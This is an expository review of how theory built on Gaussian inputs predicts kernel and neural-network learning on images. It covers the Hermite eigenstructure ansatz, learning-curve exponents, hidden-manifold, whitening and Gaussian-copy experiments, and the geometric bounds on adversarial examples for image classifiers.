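*Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* replaces the numerical eigenfunctions with a formula, the Hermite eigenstructure ansatz, which follows from modeling images as anisotropic Gaussian data.

For the derivation in one dimension, let x be normal with variance γ, and let the kernel be exp(−(x − x′)²/(2σ²)) with σ² much larger than γ. The kernel's features are then approximately 1, x/σ, x²/(√2σ²) and so on, each much smaller than the one before. The first eigenfunction is therefore nearly constant. The second is proportional to x, with eigenvalue γ/σ². The feature x² overlaps with the constant, and removing this overlap leaves the Hermite polynomial h₂(x/√γ), with eigenvalue γ²/σ⁴. Each higher power gives the next Hermite polynomial in the same way.

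With many inputs, let γᵢ be the variance along the i-th principal component, and let zᵢ be that component divided by its standard deviation. Each eigenfunction is a product of Hermite polynomials in the zᵢ. If αᵢ is the degree in zᵢ and |α| is the total degree, the eigenvalue is

λ_α = c_|α| ∏ γᵢ^αᵢ.

Only the constants c₀, c₁, c₂, … depend on the kernel. They come from expanding the kernel as Σ c_ℓ(x·x′)^ℓ/ℓ! for inputs of typical length. For the Gaussian kernel, c_ℓ is proportional to 1/σ^(2ℓ).

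With σ² = 10 and all variances equal to 1, every linear function has a relative eigenvalue of 0.1, every quadratic one 0.01 and every cubic one 0.001. No function has an eigenvalue in between, so the error falls in steps. If the variances are instead 1, 0.5 and 0.05, the linear functions have eigenvalues 0.1, 0.05 and 0.005. The product z₁z₂ has eigenvalue 0.1² × 1 × 0.5 = 0.005, so the kernel learns it at the same time as the linear function z₃. With hundreds of different variances, the eigenvalues of different degrees overlap so much that the steps merge into a smooth curve.

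The formula also gives a prediction for isotropic data of MNIST's size. For the kernel exp(x·x′/784), every polynomial of degree ℓ has the eigenvalue 784^(−ℓ). Solving for the threshold at n = 60,000 without a penalty gives a learnability of 99% for linear functions, 13% for quadratic ones and 0.02% for cubic ones. The predicted error on a purely quadratic target is about 84% of the target's variance.

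The proofs supporting the ansatz all assume Gaussian data. The paper proves that the ansatz becomes exact for a very wide Gaussian kernel, and for other kernels of the form above when each c_ℓ is much smaller than the one before. Wortsman and Loureiro (2025), in *Kernel ridge regression under power-law data*, independently found upper and lower bounds on the eigenvalues that agree with the formula up to constant factors. For polynomial kernels, Rizzi, Wortsman Zurich and Loureiro (2026), in *Learning between the peaks*, prove that the formula becomes exact as the participation ratio of the covariance grows without bound.

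Rizzi and colleagues then work out how the steps disappear when the i-th variance is proportional to i⁻ᵃ. For a below 1, a degree-m part of the target that lies along the main directions needs only about d^(m(1−a)) examples, compared with d^m for isotropic inputs. With a = ½ and d = 784, such a quadratic function needs about 784 examples instead of 614,656. Label noise still causes error peaks near d, d² and so on, but they shrink as a grows. The drops in error from learning the target therefore occur at different sample sizes from the peaks caused by fitting noise, whereas the two coincide for isotropic inputs.

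When a is above 1, the effective dimension stays finite no matter how many pixels are added. The error then falls as a power of n if the target's coefficients shrink fast enough, and otherwise drops abruptly. The image spectra that Levi and Oz measured have exponents between 1 and 1.5 beyond the first ten or so eigenvalues, so they fall in the a > 1 regime. The participation ratio stays bounded in this regime, so the theorem that makes the eigenvalue formula exact does not apply, and the older bounds determine the eigenvalues only up to constant factors. Experiments are needed to test whether the formula is accurate enough for images.

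### Predictions on photographs

The experiments in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* use CIFAR-5m, SVHN and ImageNet reduced to 32 × 32 pixels. In the simplest tests, the target is a single Hermite polynomial of an image's principal components, such as z₁z₂, and the prediction depends only on the data covariance. The predictions matched the measured test errors over a wide range of sample sizes, as well as the number of images needed to reduce the error to 0.5. On ImageNet, they matched the constant factors as well as the growth rates, which is the strictest test of transfer.

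Other tests used real labels, for example vehicles against animals in CIFAR-5m, and even digits against odd or prime against composite in SVHN. These tests also require estimating the target's coefficients. The Hermite polynomials are uncorrelated for Gaussian inputs but overlap slightly on images, so averaging the product of label and polynomial counts the overlapping parts twice. The paper corrects this by subtracting from each polynomial its overlap with the earlier ones. The predicted curves then followed the measured ones closely. Modelling the images as an isotropic Gaussian gave a clearly wrong curve.

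Predictions for real labels need more data than those for artificial targets. Their coefficients are estimated from 80,000 labelled images, more than MNIST contains, so the predictions explain a learning curve but could not forecast it from a small sample. However, the same coefficients work for every rotation-invariant kernel, and the method doesn't require building a kernel matrix.

Preprocessing also affects whether the predictions hold. Those for the Gaussian kernel held on CIFAR-5m images without whitening, although the images' participation ratio is only about 9. For the Laplace kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖/σ), and the neural tangent kernel, the experiments used partly whitened images rescaled to equal length. Without the rescaling, the Laplace kernel's predictions for real labels failed. The successes with these two kernels are therefore evidence about images closer to isotropic than the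 originals.

### Where the predictions fail

The paper identifies three conditions for the ansatz to work, and breaks each in turn.

The kernel must be wide enough that c_(ℓ+1)γ₁ is much smaller than c_ℓ, where γ₁ is the largest variance. For the Gaussian kernel, this means σ² must be much larger than γ₁. In a test on synthetic Gaussian data with γ₁ ≈ 0.83, the predicted eigenvalues and eigenfunctions were wrong once σ fell to about 1, so a kernel that is too narrow makes the predictions fail even when the data are Gaussian.

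Some kernels also require the inputs to have nearly equal lengths, because the constants c_ℓ describe the kernel only on a sphere. The Laplace kernel has a sharp point at x = x′ and needs a participation ratio of about 20 or more. The Gaussian kernel is smooth there and works at much lower ratios.

Finally, the data must be close enough to Gaussian. The paper compared the predicted eigenvalues and eigenfunctions with numerical ones, using a Gaussian kernel of width 3 and 8,000 examples from each dataset. The agreement was best for CIFAR-10, followed by SVHN, MNIST, and a table of mushroom characteristics, though even for the mushrooms, larger predicted eigenvalues roughly went with larger measured ones. The first few principal components also become less normally distributed in this order, but the four datasets differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot establish that this is the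 cause.

MNIST is therefore a harder test than the photographs for which the method works. Bordelon and colleagues used the same kind of error formula on MNIST but took the eigenfunctions from the images themselves, and their predictions matched the measurements. Treating the kernel's features as Gaussian is thus harmless for squared error on these digits. The problem seems to come from treating the pixels as Gaussian, which distorts the eigenfunctions.

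### The order in which networks learn polynomials

The eigenvalue formula also makes a prediction about networks trained outside the lazy regime, where no fixed kernel describes them. *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* reports an experiment that trained three-layer ReLU networks to fit single Hermite polynomials, with fresh examples at every step. For each polynomial, it recorded the number of steps needed to reach an error of 0.1, multiplied by the learning rate.

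The time a feature-learning network took to learn a polynomial with eigenvalue λ_α was proportional to λ_α^(−1/2) on both Gaussian data and CIFAR-5m images. In lazy training, it is proportional to 1/λ_α. If one polynomial's eigenvalue is 100 times smaller than another's, a lazy network takes 100 times as long to learn it, but a feature-learning network takes only 10 times as long. Both kinds of network learn the polynomials in the same order. The exponent of −1/2 did not change with the width, depth, batch size, learning rate or covariance, but even stronger feature learning gave an exponent of about −0.4.

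The formula orders polynomials by the variances of the components they contain as well as by their degree. A product of two high-variance components can therefore come before a linear function of a low-variance one, which never happens with isotropic inputs. The result is unproven, and each network learned only one polynomial. It does not show that a network trained on digit labels, which mix many polynomials, learns them in this order.

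### Decay exponents on MNIST and CIFAR-10

When the error falls as n^(−β), the exponent β gives a coarser summary of the learning curve. Spigler, Geiger and Wyart (2019), in *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods*, measured β for separating odd from even digits in MNIST and two groups of five classes in CIFAR-10. It was about 0.4 for MNIST and 0.1 for CIFAR-10, so halving the error takes about 6 times as many images on MNIST and about 1,000 times as many on CIFAR-10. The exponent was nearly the same for Gaussian and Laplace kernels, and for regression (measured by squared error) and classification (measured by the share of wrong labels).

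Isotropic theory predicts no such power law when n and d are both large. At d = 784, the error should be nearly flat between the steps for linear and quadratic functions. With the kernel exp(x·x′/784) and a quadratic target, the formulas above give an error of 1.10 times the target's variance at 6,000 examples and 0.84 times at 60,000. Ten times as much data therefore reduces the error by 24%, compared with 60% under a power law with exponent 0.4.

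If d stays fixed while n grows, isotropic theory predicts a power law, but with a tiny exponent β. A kernel interpolates between neighbouring examples, and the distance to the nearest one shrinks only as n^(−1/d). For examples on a regular grid, Spigler and colleagues prove that β = 2s/d when the target is random with about s continuous derivatives and the kernel is suitable. Simulations with random points on a sphere match this result. For very rough targets, such as random functions drawn with a Laplace kernel, the exponent is 1/d, or 0.0013 for 784 pixels. An exponent of 0.4 in 784 dimensions would require a target with about 157 continuous derivatives, which is implausible for digit labels.

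Replacing the pixel count with an effective dimension removes most of the difficulty. Spigler and colleagues measured how fast the distance between nearest neighbours shrinks as the dataset grows, and found a dimension of about 15 for MNIST and 35 for CIFAR-10. With these dimensions, the measured exponents correspond to about 3 and 1.75 derivatives. The labels must also vary fairly smoothly across the images, because very rough targets in 15 and 35 dimensions would have exponents of only 0.07 and 0.03.

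Kernel eigenfunctions allow a check that doesn't require estimating the data's dimension. As in linear regression with power-law variances, the error after n examples is roughly the sum of the target's squared eigenfunction coefficients beyond the n-th. Spigler and colleagues estimated these coefficients from the images and labels, and found that their squares fell as the −1.36 power of rank for MNIST and the −1.07 power for CIFAR-10. Summing the tails gives predicted exponents of 0.36 and 0.07, close to the measured 0.4 and 0.1. The remaining difference matters for CIFAR-10, where halving the error would take about 20,000 times as many images at an exponent of 0.07, compared with about 1,000 times at 0.1.

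## Experiments that train the same network on Gaussian and image inputs

The formulas for kernel regression describe neural networks only when the hidden weights barely change during training. For networks that learn features, the most direct test of Gaussian theory is to train the same network in the same way on Gaussian inputs and on images, so that any difference in behaviour comes from the data.

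### Odd and even digits against a Gaussian teacher

In 2019 Goldt and colleagues trained the kind of network that Saad and Solla's equations describe on both MNIST images and isotropic Gaussian inputs. The network had 784 inputs and a few hidden units with S-shaped activation functions. In the MNIST task, it had to separate odd digits from even ones. In the Gaussian task, a random teacher network with four hidden units labelled the inputs. The two training sets were the same size.

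They first trained two networks on the same task from different random starting weights and counted how often their answers differed. With three or more hidden units, two networks trained on MNIST disagreed on about as many test digits as each misclassified. On Gaussian inputs, which neither had seen in training, the networks disagreed more often as the number of hidden units grew. Two networks trained on the Gaussian task gave almost identical answers on Gaussian inputs if they had at least as many hidden units as the teacher.

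The likely reason is that training determines the weights only along directions in which the inputs vary. If a pixel is zero in every training image, the gradient for its weight is always zero, so the weight keeps its random starting value. That weight doesn't affect the output on digits, but it does on a Gaussian input, which has a value of about 1 or −1 at that pixel. Isotropic inputs vary in every direction, so training on them determines all the weights. In many Gaussian theorems, the measure of success is the overlap between the student's weights and the teacher's. This measure has no direct counterpart on MNIST, where networks with quite different weights classify the digits equally well.

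The second comparison was between learning curves for a student with three hidden units. On the Gaussian task, the test error stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly, as the theory predicts, whereas on MNIST it fell without a visible plateau. Training only the first layer gave the same result as training both.

These networks are much smaller than practical ones, but they are the right size for testing the theory, because its equations assume a small, fixed number of hidden units. Their size therefore cannot explain the missing plateau. We also cannot conclude anything from it about wide or deep networks.

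### The hidden manifold model

To find out which property of MNIST matters, Goldt and colleagues built artificial data called the hidden manifold model. Each input starts as D independent standard normal numbers c₁, …, c_D, its hidden coordinates. A fixed matrix F and a simple nonlinear function f turn them into N pixels:

xᵢ = f(Σᵣ cᵣFᵣᵢ/√D).

The experiments mostly used D = 10 and the sign function for f. Each pixel's value then shows which side of a random plane through the origin the ten-dimensional point c is on. The labels come from a random two-layer network applied to c, so they depend on where an input lies among the possible inputs and are not a simple function of its pixels.

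The model changes both the inputs and the labels, and Goldt and colleagues also tested each change separately. They gave hidden-manifold inputs labels from a teacher that acts on the pixels. Isotropic inputs have no hidden coordinates, so the reverse case cannot be constructed exactly. As a substitute, they trained a four-unit network on MNIST to about 5% error and used it to label Gaussian inputs.

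| Inputs | Labels | Visible plateau | Two trained networks agree on Gaussian inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic Gaussian | Random teacher acting on the inputs | Yes | Yes |
| Isotropic Gaussian | Teacher trained on MNIST | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden manifold | Random teacher acting on the pixels | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden manifold | Function of the hidden coordinates | No | No |
| MNIST | Odd or even | No | No |

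Only the full model reproduced both MNIST findings. In the fourth row, large networks agreed on half of the Gaussian inputs, which is no better than chance.

How the labels are generated matters because a teacher acting on the pixels has the same form as the student. A large enough student can therefore match it exactly, and the training set is big enough for training to find the matching weights. If the labels are instead a function of the hidden coordinates, no small student can reproduce that function exactly, so different networks learn different approximations, which need to be good only on the inputs that occur.

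The model remains solvable if D grows in proportion to N. The projections on the weight vectors then become normally distributed, by the Gaussian equivalence theorem, and a closed set of equations again describes online training. In the published version of the work, *Modeling the Influence of Data Structure on Learning in Neural Networks*, Goldt, Mézard and colleagues (2020) use these equations to show that the final error rises with D/N. They find that the learning rate hardly affects it, whereas in the standard setup with noisy labels the final error is proportional to the learning rate.

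The published version adds a test in which structured inputs alone reproduce the pattern seen on images. Arpit and colleagues first ran this test on CIFAR-10. It involves training 100 networks with 4,096 hidden units for a single pass through the data and counting how many classify each training image correctly. Some CIFAR-10 images are easy, in that nearly all the networks get them right, and others are hard, in that nearly all get them wrong. Goldt and colleagues found similarly easy and hard examples among hidden-manifold inputs with either kind of label, but not among Gaussian inputs. With shuffled labels, no dataset had easy or hard examples.

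### Plateaus that are too low to see

Yoshida and Okada attribute the missing plateaus only to the covariance of the inputs. They solved their equations for a student and a teacher with two hidden units each. When all the covariance eigenvalues are equal, reducing them makes the plateau longer but much lower. When the eigenvalues take two values with a fixed average of 1, moving the two values apart shortens the plateau.

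The arcsine formula for S-shaped units shows how strongly the height depends on the scale of the inputs. Suppose the teacher's two weight vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, and the inputs have variance μ in every direction. The best error the student can reach before its units specialise is

(2/π) [arcsin(2u) − 2 arcsin(u)], with u = μ/(2 + 2μ).

The error at the plateau is 0.0116 for μ = 1, or 3.5% of the error from predicting zero. For μ = 0.112, the average eigenvalue that Yoshida and Okada report for MNIST, it is 0.00008, or 0.13%. S-shaped units are almost linear when their inputs are small, so the nearly linear function that the student learns first is already almost right. A plateau this low is invisible on an ordinary plot, and Yoshida and Okada suggest that MNIST training may have long plateaus that nobody notices.

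They contrast MNIST with the Iris dataset, which contains four measurements of each of 150 flowers. Small networks trained on Iris do have visible plateaus. They give the average eigenvalue for Iris as 15.9. But this figure and the one for MNIST match the average squared values of the raw data, not the variances, and the theory assumes inputs with mean zero. The average variance of the Iris measurements is only about 1.1, so the contrast between the datasets is weaker evidence than it seems.

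The explanation also depends on the labels. It applies when a teacher with two S-shaped units labels the MNIST images, because a linear function can closely approximate that teacher. A linear function is much worse at separating odd from even digits, so the explanation would not account for a low plateau in that task.

The hidden manifold results are a further difficulty because a wide spread of eigenvalues was not enough to remove the plateau. With D = 10 and the sign function, about two thirds of the variance lies in ten directions, each with about 50 times the average variance. These eigenvalues are far more spread out than any in Yoshida and Okada's two-value calculation, yet the plateau remained until the labels also depended on the hidden coordinates. The two groups used different numbers of hidden units, so their results do not strictly contradict each other.

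In the 2020 version, Goldt and colleagues report that plateaus do occur on images. They trained networks of several sizes on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and hidden-manifold data. All the networks first reached roughly the error of a network with one hidden unit and stayed there for a while. The error of the larger networks then fell further as their units specialised. The plateau is hard to recognise in a single learning curve but clear when comparing networks of different sizes.

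The two versions also used different starting weights, with a standard deviation of 1 for the S-shaped networks of 2019 and 0.001 in 2020. Smaller weights reduce the initial difference δ between the hidden units, and in the isotropic theory the time to escape the plateau is proportional to ln(1/δ). For 784 inputs and ordinary starting weights, this logarithm is about 3.3. Making δ a thousand times smaller adds 6.9, so the plateau should be about three times as long. Whether a plateau is visible on MNIST therefore depends on the starting weights as well as the data. The theory's account of specialisation holds on images at least qualitatively, but the experiments do not test its predicted durations.

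### Gaussian copies of image classes

The experiments so far replace images with data that differ from them in many ways at once. A more selective method keeps the mean and covariance of each class and discards everything else. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt, 2023) fits one Gaussian to each of CIFAR-10's ten classes and draws a new training set from this mixture. It also uses two more realistic copies of CIFAR-10, one generated by ten generative adversarial networks, one per class, and the other, CIFAR-5m, generated by a diffusion model.

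They trained the same network, from the same starting weights, on each copy and on the original, and always tested it on real CIFAR-10 images. For ResNet-18, training on the Gaussian copy gave the same accuracy as training on real images for about the first 50 steps. The match lasted about 1,000 steps for the adversarial networks' images and about 2,000 for CIFAR-5m. The copies ranked in the same order for dense two-layer networks, two other convolutional networks, a vision transformer, and a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet.

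With 128 images per step, 50 steps use 6,400 images, about an eighth of the training set. The full run of 200 passes takes about 78,000 steps, so the Gaussian copy is an adequate substitute for the images in less than 0.1% of training. Even in this phase, isotropic noise is not enough, because the copy includes the covariance of each class and the differences between the class means.

A solvable example shows why the statistics affect training in this order. Refinetti and colleagues trained a single unit to separate two classes, each filling a rectangle in the plane of the first two coordinates. The other coordinates are standard normal noise. While the weights are small, the unit is almost linear, and its weight vector first points along the difference between the class means. It then turns towards Fisher's linear discriminant, which gives less weight to directions in which each class varies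 widely. Finally, fourth-order statistics turn it towards the direction that separates the rectangles perfectly. A unit trained on the Gaussian copy stops at the linear discriminant. The equations for Gaussian inputs predicted the error on the rectangles correctly early in training but not later.

Training set size had a similar effect to training length. With few examples, units trained on the rectangles were as accurate as those trained on the Gaussian copy, and their accuracy diverged only as the sample grew. A Gaussian formula may therefore work on a small sample and fail on a larger one from the same source.

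Refinetti and colleagues tested whether the copies fail because a class contains several clusters, which a single Gaussian cannot represent. They merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two and compared a copy made of two Gaussians with one made of ten. A small convolutional network matched its performance on real images for equally long with either copy. The early failure therefore seems to come from non-Gaussian structure within the classes, although ten Gaussians gave better accuracy at the end of training.

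Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) reversed the procedure in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, training networks on real images and testing them on altered ones. One test shifts and stretches the images of one class until their mean and covariance match those of another class. In one dimension, suppose the first class has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and the second has mean 5 and standard deviation 3. The value 3 is one standard deviation above the first mean, so it becomes 5 + 3 × 1 = 8. The transformation changes the images as little as possible while matching these statistics, so an aeroplane given the mean and covariance of the bird class keeps much of its shape.

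Early in training, the networks often assigned an altered CIFAR-10 image to the class whose statistics it had been given. ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, did this for over 40% of images after 1,024 steps, compared with 10% expected by chance. The proportion later fell, often below 10%, as the networks began to rely on other features. The step counts are not comparable with those of Refinetti and colleagues, because these networks trained with a different optimiser and a learning rate that rose slowly over the first 2,000 steps.

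Another test used artificial images drawn from a Gaussian with the mean and covariance of each class. Accuracy on these samples also rose and then fell for most datasets, but it hardly fell on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Belrose and colleagues point out that samples with the right mean, covariance and range of brightness look like real digits, while CIFAR-10 samples made the same way look nothing like their classes.

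MNIST is therefore an easy test for Gaussian theory, provided that each digit has its own Gaussian. The MNIST classifier for which Yaakoubi and colleagues found clear deviations had two different digits in each class. A network that keeps its accuracy on Gaussian digits may still use higher-order statistics, because the test shows only that it can reach that accuracy without them.

### Whitened images

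Whitening equalises the variances and keeps the higher-order structure, the opposite of what a Gaussian copy does. *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable* (Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020) used whitening to test how much networks rely on the unequal variances of images.

Their theorem applies to any network with a dense first layer and isotropic random starting weights. Such a network is a rotation-invariant learner, so it can use a test image only through its inner products with the training images. If the training and test images are whitened together, and their total number is no greater than the number of pixels, all the images end up with the same length and perpendicular to each other. Two upright 1s are then no more alike than a 1 and a 0, so the network can do no better than chance.

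In this extreme case, whitened images are harder to learn from than isotropic Gaussian inputs, whose inner products are small but not zero. The minimum-norm exact fit to n Gaussian examples explains a fraction n/d of the variance of a noiseless linear target, but on fully whitened images it explains none.

Experiments with three-layer dense networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 confirmed the prediction. Accuracy was at chance when the whitened dataset had fewer images than dimensions, and it recovered only gradually as the dataset grew. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on raw and whitened images still differed by 20% at the largest dataset size, which had over ten times as many examples as dimensions.

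Wadia and colleagues also count the numbers that are enough to describe everything in the data that can affect such a network's predictions. Whitening reduces this count by d(d + 1)/2, the number of distinct entries in the covariance matrix. For 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, that is only about 3% of the total. The size of the accuracy gap therefore suggests that the covariance is unusually useful for this task.

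A linear model shows one way unequal variance can help. After training for time t, the model has learned a fraction 1 − exp(−λt) of the weight along a direction with variance λ. At t = 0.3, it has learned 95% of the weight along a direction with variance 10, but only 3% along one with variance 0.1. If the labels depend mainly on high-variance directions and the others contribute mostly noise, stopping at this point gives good predictions. On whitened data, the model learns all directions at the same rate, so it cannot fit the signal without also fitting the noise.

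The networks fitted the training labels much faster on whitened images, needing about a hundredth as many passes when the dataset was large. Flat spectra delayed learning in Ricci and colleagues' texture experiments, but those experiments measured when a network began to distinguish the classes. The results are consistent because a network can fit its training labels by memorising them.

The theorem does not cover convolutional networks, but wide residual networks also lost accuracy on whitened CIFAR-10 images. The images' original variances are not necessarily ideal either. Second-order optimisers, which rescale the gradient by the curvature of the loss, have much the same effect as whitening. On 10,240 CIFAR-10 images, an optimiser intermediate between ordinary gradient descent and a full second-order method gave a lower test loss than ordinary gradient descent.

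### Local filters from non-Gaussian inputs

A network trained on a Gaussian surrogate can reach nearly the same accuracy as one trained on the original data and still learn very different features. Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) show this in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, using artificial 28 × 28 images. They start from Gaussian noise z in which neighbouring pixels are correlated, and compute each pixel as erf(gz/√2), rescaled to variance 1. For small g, the images are almost Gaussian. For large g, most pixels are close to one of two values, and sharp edges separate light patches from dark ones. The two classes differ in how far the correlations extend, 2.8 pixels in one and 5.6 in the other.

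A dense two-layer network with 100 hidden units learned to tell the classes apart with over 98% accuracy. About half of its units developed local filters, with large weights in one small region and almost none elsewhere, and the other units developed wave-like patterns. Together, the local filters covered the whole image. In a one-dimensional version of the task, they closely resembled the filters of a convolutional network trained on the same task.

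Ingrosso and Goldt then trained the network on Gaussian inputs with exactly the same covariance in each class as before. The accuracy was only slightly lower, but no local filters appeared. They measured localisation by Σwᵢ⁴/(Σwᵢ²)², which is 1/784 for equal weights on every pixel and 1/16 for equal weights on 16 pixels. This ratio stayed near zero throughout training on the Gaussian inputs.

A simplified equation for a single unit explains the difference. It has one term that depends on the covariance and another that depends on the fourth-order cumulant, the part of the fourth-order statistics that is zero for Gaussian data. If the covariance depends only on the distance between pixels, its eigenvectors are waves that extend over the whole image, and the covariance term alone leads to a combination of a few of these waves. Removing the cumulant term eliminated the local filters.

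Localisation also invalidates the Gaussian formulas, because the output of a filter with only a few large weights need not be close to normally distributed. In a one-dimensional test with 400 inputs and eight hidden units, the formulas predicted the error accurately until the filters began to localise, but not afterwards.

*Data-driven emergence* thus shows that non-Gaussian inputs can produce local filters, but it does not show that photographs do so in ordinary training. Some of its experiments used 100,000 training examples per input dimension, or 40 million for 20 × 20 images. Ingrosso and Goldt note that dense networks trained to classify real images do not develop convolutional structure without special techniques such as pruning. *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields* (2025) continues the analysis, also using a model of natural images. It derives the learning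 dynamics of a single nonlinear unit, shows which higher-order properties of the inputs make the unit's filter local, and finds that the predictions extend to networks with many units.

### Feature learning against lazy training on images

On isotropic Gaussian inputs, networks that learn features need far fewer examples than lazy ones when the target depends on only a few directions. But in *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks*, Petrini, Vanden-Eijnden and colleagues (2022) found that dense networks had lower test error with lazy training than with feature learning on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They computed the lazy version exactly, with the neural tangent kernel, and approximated the feature-learning version by averaging networks with 1,000 hidden units.

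They explain this by the smoothness of the learned function. Feature learning concentrates the hidden weights on a few directions, at most about one per training example. A ReLU network's output bends wherever a hidden unit switches on or off, so a function built from few directions has sharper bends than one built from many. This helps if the target depends on a few directions and hurts if it varies smoothly in all of them.

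Petrini and colleagues calculate how much feature learning increases the error when the inputs lie on the m-dimensional surface of a sphere and the target is random and smooth. For a very smooth target, the error falls with the number of training examples n as n^(−(m+3)/m) with feature learning and as n^(−(2m+2)/m) with the neural tangent kernel. For m = 4, doubling n divides the error by about 3.4 with feature learning and 5.7 with the kernel. Simulations with a constant target supported the predicted exponents.

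These exponents probably do not explain the gap on images. The two methods have different exponents only if the target has more than about (m + 3)/2 derivatives, which is nine for m = 15. The kernel learning curves of Spigler and colleagues suggested that MNIST has a dimension of about 15 but that its target has only about three derivatives. The gap could come from constant factors, or from directions in which the labels are much smoother than average.

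Small deformations of an image, which shift and bend its parts without changing what it shows, are plausible directions of this kind. Petrini and colleagues deformed test images so that each pixel moved by about one position. They divided the resulting change in the network's output by the change from random noise of the same size. This ratio was lower for lazy training on all three datasets. The result fits the explanation but is a correlation, because they did not vary sensitivity to deformations while keeping everything else fixed.

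The mechanism from Gaussian theory also appears on images. The feature-learning networks became less sensitive to uninformative pixels at the image edges, much as a student learns to ignore irrelevant directions in a single-index task, but on these benchmarks the loss of smoothness outweighed that gain.

On unmodified images, Ghorbani and colleagues found that the trained network did as well as the kernels or slightly better. Which does better seems to depend on details of training, but neither study found anything like the large advantage for the network that Gaussian single-index theory predicts. The labels may be the main reason for this gap between theory and experiment. In the 2025 experiments that used single Hermite polynomials as targets, feature-learning networks had the same advantage in training speed on CIFAR-5m images as on Gaussian inputs.

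The effect of feature learning also depends on the architecture. Petrini and colleagues note that feature learning helps modern convolutional networks on images, and that these networks become less sensitive to deformations during training, whereas dense networks become more sensitive. Most proofs that feature learning helps concern dense networks, so they do not explain why it helps the architectures people use for images.

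## Limits on adversarial robustness proved for Gaussian data and measured on images

An adversarial example is an image changed too little for a person to notice but enough to make an accurate classifier give a wrong answer. In 2018, several groups used the geometry of Gaussian and spherical distributions to argue that no classifier can avoid such examples in high dimension. The argument depends mainly on how the inputs are distributed, so researchers can test it on a set of images without training a network.

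### Why most Gaussian inputs lie close to an error

Suppose a classifier errs on 1% of N(0, I_d) inputs, namely those with w·x > 2.33 for some unit vector w. An input outside this half-space is 2.33 − w·x away from it. Since w·x is standard normal, half of all inputs lie within 2.33 of an error, and 99% lie within 4.65. A typical input at d = 784 has length 28, so changing an input by about 8% of that length is enough to cause an error for half of the inputs. The distance of 2.33 does not depend on d, while the typical length grows as √d, so the relative change shrinks as d grows.

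Errors of any other shape are at least as close. According to the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, proved in the 1970s, a half-space has the fewest inputs within a given distance of it among all sets of the same probability. If the errors have probability α, the share of inputs within ε of an error is therefore at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. For example, if a classifier errs on the longest 1% of inputs at d = 784, half of all inputs are within about 1.65 of an error.

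The change must point in the right direction. In the half-space example, a random change of length 2.33 typically moves w·x by only 0.08, which raises the error rate from 1% to about 1.02%. A classifier can therefore be accurate, even under random noise, while almost every input has an error nearby.

### Versions for spheres, generated images and pixels

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained networks to tell apart two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. If a network misclassifies a fraction α of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√d, where d is the dimension and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. A ReLU network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million test points, but an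 attack that searched only along the sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. The bound is about 0.23 for an error rate of one in ten million, so the network's robustness was not far from the best possible for its accuracy.

The theorem applies only to classifiers that make errors. A network with squared activations, trained on unlimited data, learned to separate the spheres perfectly and had no adversarial examples. The other networks are vulnerable on this dataset because their error rates are tiny but not zero.

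Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, do not assume that the images themselves are Gaussian. They suppose that a generator turns a standard Gaussian vector into an image and stretches distances by at most a factor L. If no class contains more than half of the images, the share of images within η of one that the classifier labels differently is at least

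1 − √(π/2) exp(−η²/(2L²)).

At η = 2L this is 83%. The bound concerns any change of label, so it applies even to a perfect classifier.

Fawzi and colleagues computed the bound for CIFAR-10 using a generator with 100 Gaussian inputs. It implies that a change of at most 10% of an image's length can alter the label of at least a quarter of the images. The networks they tested were far more fragile. A change of 0.02% was enough to do this for an ordinary network, and 0.2% for one with adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered to fool it. The bound is correct for the generated images but doesn't explain most of the fragility.

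Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, consider images whose pixels lie between 0 and 1. Let U be the highest probability density of a class, relative to a uniform distribution over all possible images. If the classifier assigns at most half of all possible images to that class, the share of the class that it either misclassifies or can be made to misclassify by a change of length ε is at least

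1 − U exp(−2πε²)/(2πε).

For uniformly random pixels, U = 1, and the share at ε = 1 is 99.97%. But if a class fills only a cube with sides of ½, U is 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, and the bound is uninformative below about ε = 9.3. Images of one digit occupy a tiny fraction of pixel space, so their U is very large.

*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) shows that a robust classifier exists for two classes on a sphere in 100 dimensions when both classes occupy small regions of the sphere.

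### Enlarged digits and unequal variances

The inevitability argument suggests that larger images should be easier to attack. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) notes that the argument requires U to stay bounded as the dimension grows. Shafahi and colleagues show how this condition can fail. They replace each MNIST pixel with a 2 × 2 block of identical pixels, which raises the dimension from 784 to 3,136. U rises steeply because most combinations of pixels never occur. All distances between images double, and so does each image's length as a vector. For every possible classifier, the change needed to fool it also doubles, so it stays the same relative to the length of an image.

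In experiments, adversarially trained networks followed this rule closely, whereas ordinary networks became more vulnerable on the enlarged digits, so the extra vulnerability must come from training, not a limit set by the data. Networks were also much easier to fool on CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 dimensions, than on the enlarged digits. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of the photographs.

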